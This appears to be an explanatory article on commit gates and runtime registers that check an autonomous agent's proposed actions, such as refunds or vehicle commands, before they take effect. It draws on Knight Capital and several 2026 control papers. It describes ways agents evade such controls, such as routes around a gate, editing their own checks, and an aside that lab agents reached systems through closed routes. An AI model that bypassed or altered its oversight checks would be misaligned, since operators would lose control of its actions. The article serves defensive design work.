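# Commit gates and runtime registers: checking an autonomous system's action before it takes effect

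## What a commit gate and a runtime register are

A commit gate is a check made after an autonomous system decides to act and before the action takes effect. The action goes ahead only if stated conditions, called constraints, are true at that moment. A runtime register stores the current facts that the gate reads and the result of each check. The autonomous system may be a machine such as a vehicle, or a software agent, which is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and acts through tools such as a payment service. Either kind of system will sometimes choose wrongly, and some wrong actions are harmful or impossible to undo.

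### From observation to effect

An autonomous system works in a loop. It observes (a customer's message, a database row, a camera frame), decides what to do, and issues a request for one specific action. This request, called the proposal, specifies the exact action, including its target and amounts. Without a gate, the proposal goes straight to the sink, the component that carries out the action, such as a database, a payment service or a motor drive. A gate checks the proposal before the action takes effect. The check must happen no later than the commit point, the last moment at which the effect can still be withheld.

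The gate returns one of three answers. *Commit* releases the proposal to the sink, *block* refuses it, and *defer* holds it for a person or for better evidence. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three. *MetaAct* (2026), a system for language agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, has a gate that returns only 1 or 0, and a 0 sends the agent back to replan. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) labels a repair rejected if it breaks any constraint, even if others are still unsettled, and unresolved if no violation is known but some constraints can't be settled yet. This distinction matters because a refund that is over the limit and an order database that is not responding call for different next steps.

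Once proposal and effect are separate, an agent can safely work from old information, because proposing an action changes nothing. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) formalizes this. An agent starts a task from a snapshot of the world, S_b. By the time its proposal reaches the check, the authoritative state has become S*. The proposal lists the facts it depends on, and the authoritative service puts it into effect only if those facts are current in S* and the current verifier admits it. Changes to unrelated facts don't invalidate the proposal.

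### A refund agent and a driverless vehicle

Two invented examples will serve throughout. One is an online shop whose software agent can issue refunds of at most 200 euros each and 1,000 euros a day. A customer writes that a 150-euro coat arrived torn. The agent reads the order, decides that the complaint is fair, and proposes a payment of 150 euros to the card behind that order. Call the proposed refund r and the total already refunded today T. The gate commits only if

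r ≤ 200 and T + r ≤ 1,000.

The gate can check the 200-euro limit from the proposal alone. To check the daily limit, it also needs T, which is in the register. Suppose T is 820. Adding the proposed 150 euros gives 970, so the gate commits, the payment service pays, and the register records the decision and the new total. A minute later the agent proposes 80 euros for somebody else. That is well under the limit for a single refund, but it would bring the total to 1,050, so the gate blocks the payment or defers it to a member of staff. The agent may well have started on that case when the total was still 820, and the refund would then have been within the daily limit.

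The other example is a driverless vehicle whose planning software sends speed and brake commands many times a second. Each proposal is one command, such as "hold 15 metres per second, brakes off", and the sinks are the motor drive and the brakes. One constraint might be that the vehicle must be able to stop within the clear road ahead. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second, stopping from 15 metres per second takes 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, before any allowance for delay. The command passes if the register holds a fresh reading of 40 metres of clear road, and fails if the reading is 18 metres.

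When a gate blocks a refund, the money stays where it was and the customer waits. But a vehicle keeps moving when its gate blocks a command, so the gate must send another command instead, typically one from a simpler controller that the engineers already trust.

### Training, monitoring and login

Training a model to behave well changes which actions it tends to propose, while a gate acts on each proposal regardless of the model's tendencies. Without a gate, a model that errs on one refund in a thousand still sends that refund to the payment service. *Boundary as an Execution-Time Primitive for AI-Assisted Software Development Governance* makes the same distinction between boundaries a model learns from training data and boundaries applied at execution.

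Written instructions have the same weakness. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) explains why for an assistant that picks among business functions. A rule in the prompt competes with the user's intent, the conversation so far and every other instruction, all inside one probabilistic process, whereas deterministic code evaluates the rule against the authoritative state. There is some evidence for this concern. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) put the authorization rule in the prompts of five models. When the models received no signal that an approval had changed, each usually finished the task with unauthorized effects. This result bears more on instructions than on training, since better training might teach a model to recheck the approval before it acts. Even then, the approval could lapse between the check and the action.

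A system can still learn its constraints. In *MetaAct*, a language model drafts them from failed and successful runs, and the system compiles them into fixed guards, which it tests by replaying old runs. Ordinary code still does the blocking, even as the list of things to block evolves.

*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* describes its check as a one-sided guarantee, meaning that a pass establishes only that none of the conditions somebody wrote down currently rules the action out. The refund gate above would allow a 150-euro refund to a customer whose coat arrived in perfect order, because neither constraint covers the coat's condition.

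Monitoring after the fact has a different shortcoming, because it finds a problem only once the action has taken effect. A nightly report can accurately show 1,400 euros of refunds, but by then the money has gone. ISACA's *The AI Intervention Layer From AI Proof to Runtime Control* says that such a reconstruction may support an investigation but does not amount to control. Monitoring is still useful for the cases that the constraints missed, so a sensible operator runs both.

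Some mechanisms fall between the two. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes ECLoop, which postpones a coding agent's action when the evidence for it is incomplete and tells the agent what is missing. After three postponements for the same target, ECLoop lets the action through and logs the conditions that remain unmet. This may be acceptable where a later edit can repair a bad one. But because the check only delays and records the action, an agent issuing refunds could exceed its limit by retrying.

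Permission at login determines who may use a system. The shop's agent presents its key in the morning, and the key is still valid at four in the afternoon, after the day's 1,000 euros have been spent. An approval for one particular action can also become outdated. Santos-Grueiro reports that two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without rereading the approval.

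### Older ideas behind the gate

The distinction between controlling entry to a system and controlling each action within it is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who were authorized to log in. It concluded that the defence had to be part of whatever controls the running of programs. The panel proposed the concept of a reference monitor, in which the system checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorized types of reference. The list is like a table whose rows are users and programs, whose columns are files and devices, and whose cells contain privileges such as read, write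 or execute.

Anderson required any mechanism that implements the idea to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for someone to be sure that its analysis and tests are complete. The study then applied these requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

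All three requirements largely carry over to commit gates. The second, now usually called complete mediation, means that a gated action can reach its sink only through the gate. A cell in the 1972 table can express that the refund agent may write to the payment service, but not that it may write only until today's total reaches 1,000 euros. That rule depends on a changing fact, which the register holds. Anderson also left out the conditions the monitor depends on, such as correct identification of users, physical protection and working hardware. A commit gate depends on similar conditions, and also on the facts in its register being true.

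The word "commit" comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a transformation of state that is atomic (all of it happens or none), durable (its effects survive failures) and consistent (the transformation is a correct one). The database can abandon a transaction without a trace until it commits, after which the change stands. A commit gate puts its check at the point of commit. Actions in the outside world are harder to handle, because a database cannot undo a payment or a press of the brakes. According to a reader's summary of Gray's paper, the system should perform such actions only after the commit, and the device should record that it has acted so that it ignores a repeated order.

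The interlocks used in industry are effectively commit gates with a handful of fixed conditions and often dedicated hardware to sense them. A press with an interlocked guard does not run while the guard is open, and a railway signal with interlocking cannot show "proceed" until the equipment has confirmed that the route is safe. Interlocks tend to rely on a safe fallback, since stopping a press or holding a train at a red signal is usually fine, but the vehicle in the example does not always have one.

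The parts are old, but the proposer has changed. Zheng and colleagues call atomic checks and safe retries established principles, and present the joint evaluation of these parts for agents as their contribution. A conventional program issues a payment along paths that a programmer wrote, while a language model may compose a request that nobody foresaw.

### How settled the words are

"Commit gate" appears in 2026 as a descriptive term, though not a standard one. Zheng and colleagues use it for whatever stands between an agent's proposal and the target system. As a proper name it is confusing, because unrelated projects share it. Ricky Dean Jones's working paper from May 2026 and Santos-Grueiro's paper from July both call their designs CommitGate. In Santos-Grueiro's paper, the name refers to a monitor that checks for current authority as the action takes effect. A third, unrelated *CommitGate*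 scans source code for leaked passwords and similar flaws before a programmer saves a change, called a "commit", in the version-control system Git.

Jones's *From Policy to Commit* (AlvianTech, version 0.1, 2 May 2026) starts from the complaint that policies, monitoring and audit trails don't establish whether an invalid action was physically unreachable. In its architecture, an action with consequences can execute only with authority that is fresh, scoped, attributable and non-replayable. For the refund agent, this would mean an authorization that is still valid, covers only this payment, can be traced to whoever gave it, and works once. A refusal generates a signed receipt, is recorded in an append-only audit trail, and must change nothing downstream.

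The paper claims only that, for a correctly implemented gate, no such action can execute without that authority. It expressly does not claim to prove AI safety, the correctness of a model, an organisation's compliance or trustworthy judgement, and it disclaims being a standard, a certification or an endorsement by any institution. The claim is close to a definition, because a gate that let an unauthorized refund through would not be correctly implemented, so no experiment could count against it. A buyer or reviewer would need to know whether a particular gate is correctly implemented and whether every payment actually passes through it. The paper's abstract reports no measurements on either, although the record links to accompanying software.

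Terms for these mechanisms vary. Futurium's *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, calls the commit point the "execution-finality boundary". *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), an Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses "pre-effectuation control plane" and "consequence boundary" for much the same arrangement. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the label does not imply approval. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists seven earlier systems and credits each with an idea, including tool permissions (Progent), conditions before and after a tool call (ToolGate) and the coupling of decision to effect (Atomic Decision Boundaries). It then explains how much its own design inherits from them. Someone comparing products or papers would do better to look at where the check happens and what follows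 a refusal than to rely on the name.

"Runtime register" is an even less established term, and searches of the web and of preprints in 2026 found no standard definition. Here it means the store that holds the current facts a gate reads (its state part) and the decisions the gate has made (its record part). It differs from two things with similar names. A risk register is a list of hazards that an organisation maintains, and IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens* counts it among the tools that stop at the organisation and never reach the AI itself. The Agent Registry in Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* is a catalogue of agents, tools and servers. Neither would give a gate current facts such as how much the shop has refunded since midnight.

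The thing itself does exist under other names, usually in pieces:

- *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on physical machines, defines a "runtime governance state" with four components: the active policies, the current context (environment and authority), the observations coming in, and the interventions so far, such as approvals and interruptions. This is mostly the state part, with some of the record mixed in.
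- *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) is nearer to the record part. Its prototype keeps one ledger of approvals issued and another of approvals used, so that each works once, along with a journal of final outcomes.
- *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists what a system must save at each checkpoint. At the commit of an action the list has the content of the call, a token that identifies repeats, and a saved copy of the earlier state, without which nobody can roll the action back.

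Many proposals in this field are self-published and untested. Chris Ciappa, a consultant, writes in *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance* that he sent the article to several law and technology journals and then posted it online rather than wait for their reviews. In another post, *Execution Control Isn’t Gating*, he complains of a wave of frameworks with similar language, most of which he thinks solve the wrong problem. He may be right about some of them, but without test results there is little basis for choosing between his account and theirs. *Computation Is Not Authority* goes a little further by including reference code and its measured delay on a local machine. This shows that the check can be built and how long it takes, but not how many bad actions it would stop. Both Santos-Grueiro and Zheng and colleagues counted bad actions with and without a gate,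 in test services they controlled.

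## Placing the gate where every gated action must pass

A gate has no effect on actions that go around it. The shop could write both refund limits correctly, keep the day's total up to date, and still lose money if its agent could issue refunds directly on the payment company's website. The engineer therefore starts by listing what the agent can do. For each action that matters, the engineer finds the commit point, puts the gate as close to it as possible, and closes off other ways to produce the same effect.

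### Which actions to gate

The list should cover everything the agent can do, which is usually more than its job requires. An engineer can compile it from the tools connected to the agent, the keys and logins it can reach, and the network addresses its machine can contact. In *SARC*, a design for enforcing constraints while an agent runs, Besanson (2026) asks for a stricter version that includes every tool with its input types, the cost of each action including side effects, and the longest sequence of actions the agent may take before the system stops it.

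*Computation Is Not Authority*, an Internet-Draft that Sangam Das submitted to the IETF, counts writing to an agent's long-term memory, which is easy to overlook, as an action with consequences, because a false note saved today can influence a decision next week. Das also lists writing and deleting on live systems separately from reading and drafting, so that permission for one doesn't carry over to the other.

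The next step is to rank the list by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action, how quickly and at what cost) and by reach (how much money, or how many people, it affects). For the shop's agent, the ranking might look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes, by deleting it | Nobody outside the shop | No gate |
| Read an order | A leak would be permanent | One customer's data | Ordinary access control |
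| Send a reply | No | One customer | Gate if the reply promises money |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | One parcel | Gate |
| Issue a refund | Only if the customer pays it back | Up to 200 euros each time | Gate |
| Raise the refund limit | Yes, but refunds already made stand | Every later refund | Remove from the agent |

An action's reach should include the effect of repeating it. A single wrong refund costs the shop at most 200 euros, but an agent that can issue one every few seconds could empty the account within hours, so the shop also has a daily limit.

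Gating every action would be a mistake, because each check adds delay and will sometimes refuse a good action. According to Besanson, separate constraints add nothing when every action can be undone without loss, no outside obligation applies, and errors in either direction are equally bad. Few deployments meet all three conditions throughout. Besanson therefore recommends deciding for each class of action, because a customer-service agent may answer a harmless question and decide on somebody's credit in the same conversation.

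### Finding the commit point

An engineer finds the commit point by following the request from the agent to the effect and marking the last component that can still stop the request. If the payment service pays refunds immediately, the commit point is the moment it accepts the request. If it collects refunds and sends them to the bank at midnight, the commit point is midnight, because the shop can cancel until then. The commit point for a message to a customer is usually the handover to the mail server, and for the driverless vehicle it is the moment the motor drive or the brakes act on a command.

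Adding a hold can sometimes create a later commit point. For example, the shop could keep outgoing messages in a queue for five minutes. Das applies the same idea to the chips that run AI models. The finished output would stay in protected memory until a check released it.

The engineer should also look for components that change requests in transit. A program that splits, repeats or rewrites requests creates actions that no earlier gate has checked. Suppose the shop's payment software resends a refund whenever the payment service is slow to respond. One approved refund of 150 euros could then become three payments, and a gate placed before that software would check only one of them.

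### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over 460 million dollars in this way on 1 August 2012. The faulty component was SMARS, an automated router that received customers' orders ("parent" orders) from Knight's other systems and sent each to the exchanges as one or more "child" orders.

According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, the trouble began in late July, when a technician failed to install new code on one of the router's eight servers. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped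 when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server, which began sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not have.

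Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed some customers' orders internally, all of which came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so those checks had little to find. SMARS itself had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders like these, which were for the opening auction and arrived before the market opened. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

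Monitoring did not help much either. Knight's main risk tool showed positions after trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The unmatched trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset aggregate credit or capital limits, as well as duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size. The SEC found that Knight lacked controls against erroneous and duplicate orders "at a point immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". In commit-gate terms, Knight had put its gates before the component that multiplied the orders, but the rule required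 one after it.

A gate there could have used a simple constraint. Let P be the number of shares in the parent order, S the number already traded or still on offer in the market, and c the size of the next child order. The gate commits only if

S + c ≤ P.

This has the same form as the shop's daily limit and also depends on a current fact. One part of Knight's system recognized that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. So even a gate in the right place would have failed unless Knight had given it an accurate S.

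Other failures besides the placement of the checks contributed to the loss. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Each of these failures has its own remedy, but a check at the exit would work without anyone having to predict the next fault. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data for live quotes, and had responded by fixing only that system.

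The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). A customer who trades through the broker's connection therefore does not normally run the check on its own orders. SEC staff add, in their published answers on the rule, that only authorized persons may have access to the trading technology. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

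### Five places for a gate

Designers can check a software agent's actions at several points. A gate near the agent has more information about why the agent is attempting an action, but one near the sink is harder to avoid.

| Place | Information available | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | The conversation, the plan and every step | Code without the check; an agent able to alter its own program | A few lines of code and very little delay |
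| Tool-call layer | The tool's name and arguments | Actions taken by other means | A small delay and some upkeep for each framework |
| Separate process or proxy | The request and the gate's own register | Routes around the proxy; changes made after it | Another service to run, whose failure stops the agent |
| The sink | The exact action and the sink's current data | The reasons for the action; effects in other sinks | Control over the sink, and one gate for each |
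| Hardware | The message or signal just before the effect | Most of the context | Expensive to build and slow to change |

Besanson ranks four similar places by robustness. Instructions in the prompt are weak. Code in the program that directs the agent has medium strength, because the agent may find a path that the code doesn't cover. A check in the tool itself is strong, and one wholly outside the agent's process, such as a network rule, is strongest. Besanson supports this ranking with argument rather than measurement, though it agrees with what Santos-Grueiro found about rules in prompts.

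Checks inside the agent's program have the advantage of covering the steps between tool calls as well. Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, both launched in spring 2026, work this way. Developers attach a check to a function or to the agent framework, and the check raises an error before a forbidden step runs. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, object that any function without the check remains ungoverned, and that a Python program can replace parts of itself while it runs, including its checks. They are promoting a rival design, but their objections are sound for any agent that can run code in the same process as its gate.

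### Checking tool calls with Aegis

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate at the tool-call layer. A developer can add it with two lines of code, which patch the libraries that connect the agent to its language model. When the model outputs a tool call, the patched library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server and suspends the agent until the server responds.

The server processes each call in three stages:

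1. It extracts all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If the arguments are too deep or too long to extract in full, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It compares this text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. The content counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless label doesn't disguise a dangerous call.
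3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, written in JSON Schema, a format for describing what a valid data record looks like.

A call that violates a policy is blocked, one with a high risk score waits for a person, and the rest proceed.

Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues ran against it. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent), all of them database queries that contained the word OR in a place where attackers often put it. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds (a chart in the same paper gives 8.1), and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. These delays are negligible next to the seconds that a language model takes to answer.

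The delay figures are probably a fair guide to how long such a check takes on one machine. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because the same team chose the attacks and wrote the patterns, drawing on well-documented techniques. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. None of the 48 attacks is categorized as a leak of personal data, although one of the 22 patterns is meant to detect such leaks.

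Aegis also could not enforce the shop's daily limit by itself, because a schema describes one call at a time and has no access to the day's total.

The more basic limitation is that the code that contacts the decision server runs inside the agent's program, even though the server itself is separate. Yuan and colleagues treat that code as trusted and make no claims about calls made outside the patched libraries. That may be acceptable for an agent limited to a fixed set of tools, but an agent that can write and run its own programs has an obvious way to make such calls.

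### A gate in a separate process

The Unfireable Safety Kernel puts the decision to allow an action in a separate process designed to be unavoidable. Dobrin and Chmiel set four requirements for this control. The agent must have no means of altering it. It must be on the only path to the action. If it is unreachable or its answer is invalid, the action must not happen and the agent must not start. Outsiders must be able to verify a log of allowed actions, signed with a key that the control does not hold.

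Requests pass through four checkpoints before they reach the kernel: the web server, the application, the code that calls each tool, and the client library. Each can refuse a request on its own. This catches setup mistakes, such as a test connection that bypasses the application but still goes through the web server. If a developer leaves out a checkpoint, the build fails.

Dobrin and Chmiel ran their main test on a copy of a production system that improves itself by modifying its own components. A purpose-built adversary attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused 300 more attempts, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorization requests, none of the attacks, which included forged and replayed permissions, succeeded.

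These results show that the kernel made the right decision on the requests it received. They are weaker evidence that every action has to go through it, because the adversary attacked the authorization step and the test excluded attacks outside a fixed list. Dobrin and Chmiel also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the service that supplies the policies. They did not confirm that the permitted changes persisted, and no outside team had yet attacked a live deployment.

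The paper also reports a formal proof of the running code, but it covers only the function that decides whether to let calls through after the kernel has been unreachable. That function has three possible states and two yes-or-no inputs, which makes twelve cases, and an ordinary test checks the same twelve. The code that signs permissions and evaluates policies has tests but no proof.

Delay depends heavily on load. With 20 simultaneous requests, the slowest 1 per cent took about 497 milliseconds or more, although the kernel passed a production test that limited the same measure to 10 milliseconds. Dobrin and Chmiel found that performance worsened at 100 simultaneous requests, and they have yet to study sustained heavy load. An operator would have to measure the delay under their own traffic.

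*Governed MCP* (2026) moves the check into the operating system's kernel, which controls all other programs. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) A language model reads the proposed tool call once, and the system takes the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. This takes about 330 to 360 milliseconds, compared with 0.85 to 5 seconds for a separate safety model that writes out its answer.

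Besanson would probably still object to putting a model in the gate. Besanson's rule is that a check should take no longer than the tool call itself, and asking a second model whether an action is acceptable brings back the unpredictability the gate is meant to limit. The objection seems right for a refund limit, since comparing two numbers takes microseconds. It is less convincing for questions that no simple rule can settle, such as whether a message to a customer is insulting. For those, Besanson proposes training a small fixed classifier in advance.

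### The sink and hardware

A check in the sink applies to every request, whatever its route. If the payment service enforced the shop's limits, they would apply to refunds requested by the agent, by someone with a stolen key or by a forgotten test program. The sink is also the natural place for an atomic guard, which performs the check and the effect as one indivisible operation.

The shop can add rules to its own order database, but it doesn't own the payment service, and the payment company may offer only a limit per transaction or no limit at all. The nearest place the shop can put the gate is then a proxy that holds the only key to the payment service. A sink also has little information about the reasons for an action. The payment service has the amount and the card, but no record of whether the coat arrived torn.

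For this reason it can make sense to check twice. In Das's design, a protected component with access to the context examines the action and issues a single-use permission for it. The sink then independently verifies that the permission is current and matches the action. Das counts a gateway or firewall as a check at the sink only if the action technically cannot be completed without its approval, so Knight's upstream checks would not have qualified.

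Das wants the protected component, and ideally the keys, in secure hardware so that an attacker who controls the ordinary software can't produce a valid permission. The draft is an individual submission without IETF endorsement, and it expires on 13 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Das, its only author, is an independent inventor with pending patents on related ideas.

The published measurements also come only from the reference code, a Python program that runs every component as software on one machine. The code passes its 58 tests, and a complete check takes a median of 0.39 milliseconds with no network involved. Das states that this does not indicate how fast a hardware version would be. Interlocks on presses and railways show that hardware can reliably enforce a few fixed conditions, but whether it can do so for the varied requests of a software agent remains untested.

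The hardware option suits the driverless vehicle better. A small unit between the planning computer and the motor drive could reject any speed command that is too high for the clear road ahead. It would need its own distance readings, because a fault in the planning computer could otherwise corrupt both the command and the check.

### Checks during and after the action

Some constraints can't be settled before an action starts. For example, the size of a download may be unknown when a gate approves it. Besanson divides constraints into three classes and distributes them over four enforcement points. Hard constraints must never be violated, soft constraints allow violations at a stated penalty, and escalation constraints require a person to take over.

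| Enforcement point | When it acts | Constraints it suits | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Action Gate | Before the action starts | Hard constraints; escalation when the request alone is reason enough | Both refund limits |
| Action-Time Monitor | While the action runs | Limits on running cost or time; hard constraints on actions that unfold gradually | Stop a batch of refunds when its running total reaches the limit |
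| Post-Action Auditor | After the action, before the next one | Soft constraints; unexpected side effects | Slow the agent down if refunds are well above the weekly average |
| Escalation Router | When another point flags an action | Cases for a person | Send an unusual refund to a member of staff |

Only the Pre-Action Gate is a commit gate in the full sense. The monitor can interrupt an action, such as a batch of refunds, but it cannot recover refunds already paid, and the auditor can prevent only the next action. Besanson's rule is to use the strongest point available, so a hard constraint that can be decided before the action should never be left to the auditor.

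Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds, comparing it with four simpler arrangements, including after-the-fact audits and filters on the agent's output. When the checks were exact, the agent violated no hard constraint, as one would expect when every simulated purchase must first pass an exact check. In a more useful test, Besanson introduced errors into the checks. Violations increased with the error rate of the checks, not with the number of opportunities for a violation. A shop whose agent handles more complaints would therefore gain most from making its checks more accurate.

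The agent exceeded soft limits 89.5 per cent less than it did in a version with only machine-readable policies. Besanson credits this to slowing the agent down after an overrun, which other designs could do too. The simulation was not meant to predict how well the design would work in a real purchasing department.

### Closing the other routes

Complete mediation depends on the whole installation, so the gate's own code can't guarantee it. Das notes of the reference code for the hardware draft that a software library cannot prove that every path to an effect goes through it. Besanson treats any hidden path as a violation, even if every action on it would have passed the gate.

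The most useful measure is probably to keep credentials away from the agent. In the shop, only the gate would hold the key that authorizes refunds. The agent sends its proposal to the gate, which adds the key after deciding to commit. If the agent contacts the payment service directly, even by a route that nobody thought to list, its request lacks the key and the service rejects it. Dobrin and Chmiel criticize common authorization schemes because an agent that holds its own access token also decides when to use it.

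Credentials can be in unexpected places, such as a browser that is still logged in or an old configuration file. Even if the key is hidden from the agent, a proxy that adds it to any request it receives lets the agent do anything the key allows, unless each action is checked before the key is added.

The network should likewise let the agent's machine contact only the gate and a short list of other addresses, with everything else blocked by default. Otherwise an agent whose refund tool refuses a request might obtain the same refund through a command line, a second plug-in or a web browser. In 2026, agents at leading AI laboratories reached real systems by routes that were meant to be closed. A network diagram shows only the intended design, so an operator should test from inside the agent's environment that each route is actually closed.

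The agent must also be unable to change the gate's code, constraints or register, or the process that installs new versions of the gate. An agent that writes software for the shop should not have permission to edit the repository that contains the gate. The Unfireable Safety Kernel fixes its request routes at compile time, so no request can add a new one. Policies that have to change go through a separate service that accepts changes only from certain roles.

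Switching the gate off must not help the agent either, so Dobrin and Chmiel make the agent stop when the kernel stops. This means an attacker who overloads the gate can halt the business, and they leave that risk to the operator.

Finally, the gate should be small enough for someone to inspect completely. Anderson's Honeywell system did not meet this condition. Separating the code that decides from the code that handles networks, storage and display helps, as in the twelve-case function. Changes to a small gate can still do harm, though. When Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote their kernel in another programming language, the old and new versions gave identical results on 1,000 test requests. A daily comparison on the running system then found nine differences that an earlier, sampled test had missed.

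An operator still needs a way to notice a route that everyone overlooked. An action that went around the gate isn't in the gate's own log, so a program that audits only recorded actions, such as Besanson's, will miss it. The operator has to start at the sink and compare its records with the register. Every refund on the payment company's statement should match a commit decision in the shop's register, and a refund without one means that another route exists. Dobrin and Chmiel run a background program that looks for such mismatches. It finds the route only after something has used it, so the shop should run the comparison often enough to limit how much money can leave between checks.

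## Writing constraints that a gate can check

Even a well-placed gate can check only conditions that a program can evaluate, and managers don't usually write rules in that form. The shop's managers might write, "The agent may refund a paid order once, up to 200 euros, and no more than 1,000 euros a day." An engineer has to turn this sentence into conditions on the proposal and the current state. As before, r is the proposed refund and T is the day's total so far. The order is o.

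| Words | Condition | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 euros | 0 < r ≤ 200 | The proposal |
| A paid order | paid(o) is true | The order database |
| Once | refunded(o) is false | The record of earlier refunds |
| No more than 1,000 euros a day | T + r ≤ 1,000 | A running total |

The gate commits only if all four conditions are true.

The engineer has to settle several questions that the managers' sentence leaves open. A refund of minus 500 euros would satisfy r ≤ 200 and reduce the day's total, making room for more refunds, so the amount needs a lower bound. "Once" rules out a second partial refund. To allow more than one, the shop needs to record the sum refunded for each order instead of a yes or no. "A day" could mean a calendar day or any period of 24 hours. If the total restarts at midnight, the agent can pay out 1,000 euros at 23:55 and another 1,000 ten minutes later.

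The wording of a constraint also determines what happens when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, has two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call if a condition is true, and a precondition blocks it unless a condition is true. Suppose the register has no entry for refunded(o) because the database is down. The rule "forbid the refund if the order is already refunded" then lets the refund through without warning, whereas "require that the order is not yet refunded" blocks it. The *NOMOS* compiler therefore prefers preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization. The shop should do the same for anything involving money.

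*NOMOS* also keeps the original policy sentence with each rule and returns that sentence to the agent when it blocks a call. The agent can then replan, and an auditor can compare the rule's condition with its source.

### Translating a whole policy document

A company may have a hundred pages of policy, so several systems use a language model to draft the formal rules and ordinary code to check them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) produces rules in Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon. A fixed program checks the syntax, compares the rules with a description of the available tools, and looks for contradictions. The model revises its draft until the rules are good enough. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a coverage check that each relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule.

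*VIGIL* (2026) instructs its translating model to mark a rule "Unsupported" if the model can't express it in terms of observed actions and values. "Be generous with loyal customers" would probably get this mark. The shop can use the marks to see which rules its gate will not enforce.

Any of these checks could miss a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, such as a limit of 2,000 euros where the text has 200. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) requires a formal policy to lead to the same decision as the text it translates in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. The two readings of "a day" are both reasonable, but they give different answers just after midnight.

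Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) recommends, for security rules, a partial remedy that software engineers have long used. They work out what the formal version of a requirement implies, or run it on particular scenarios, and look for results that conflict with the informal version. The shop would give the gate a few dozen invented refunds, including one at 23:55, and ask a manager whether each decision is right.

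### Rules that a gate can enforce

Schneider's paper is better known for its result about which rules a monitor can enforce at all. The monitor observes a program's steps one at a time and halts the program if the next step would break the policy. It has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions:

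- Each run of the program either satisfies the policy or breaks it, regardless of other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation is evident after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, they require that nothing bad ever happens. The refund constraints are safety properties because the bad event is a particular payment, which the gate can refuse.

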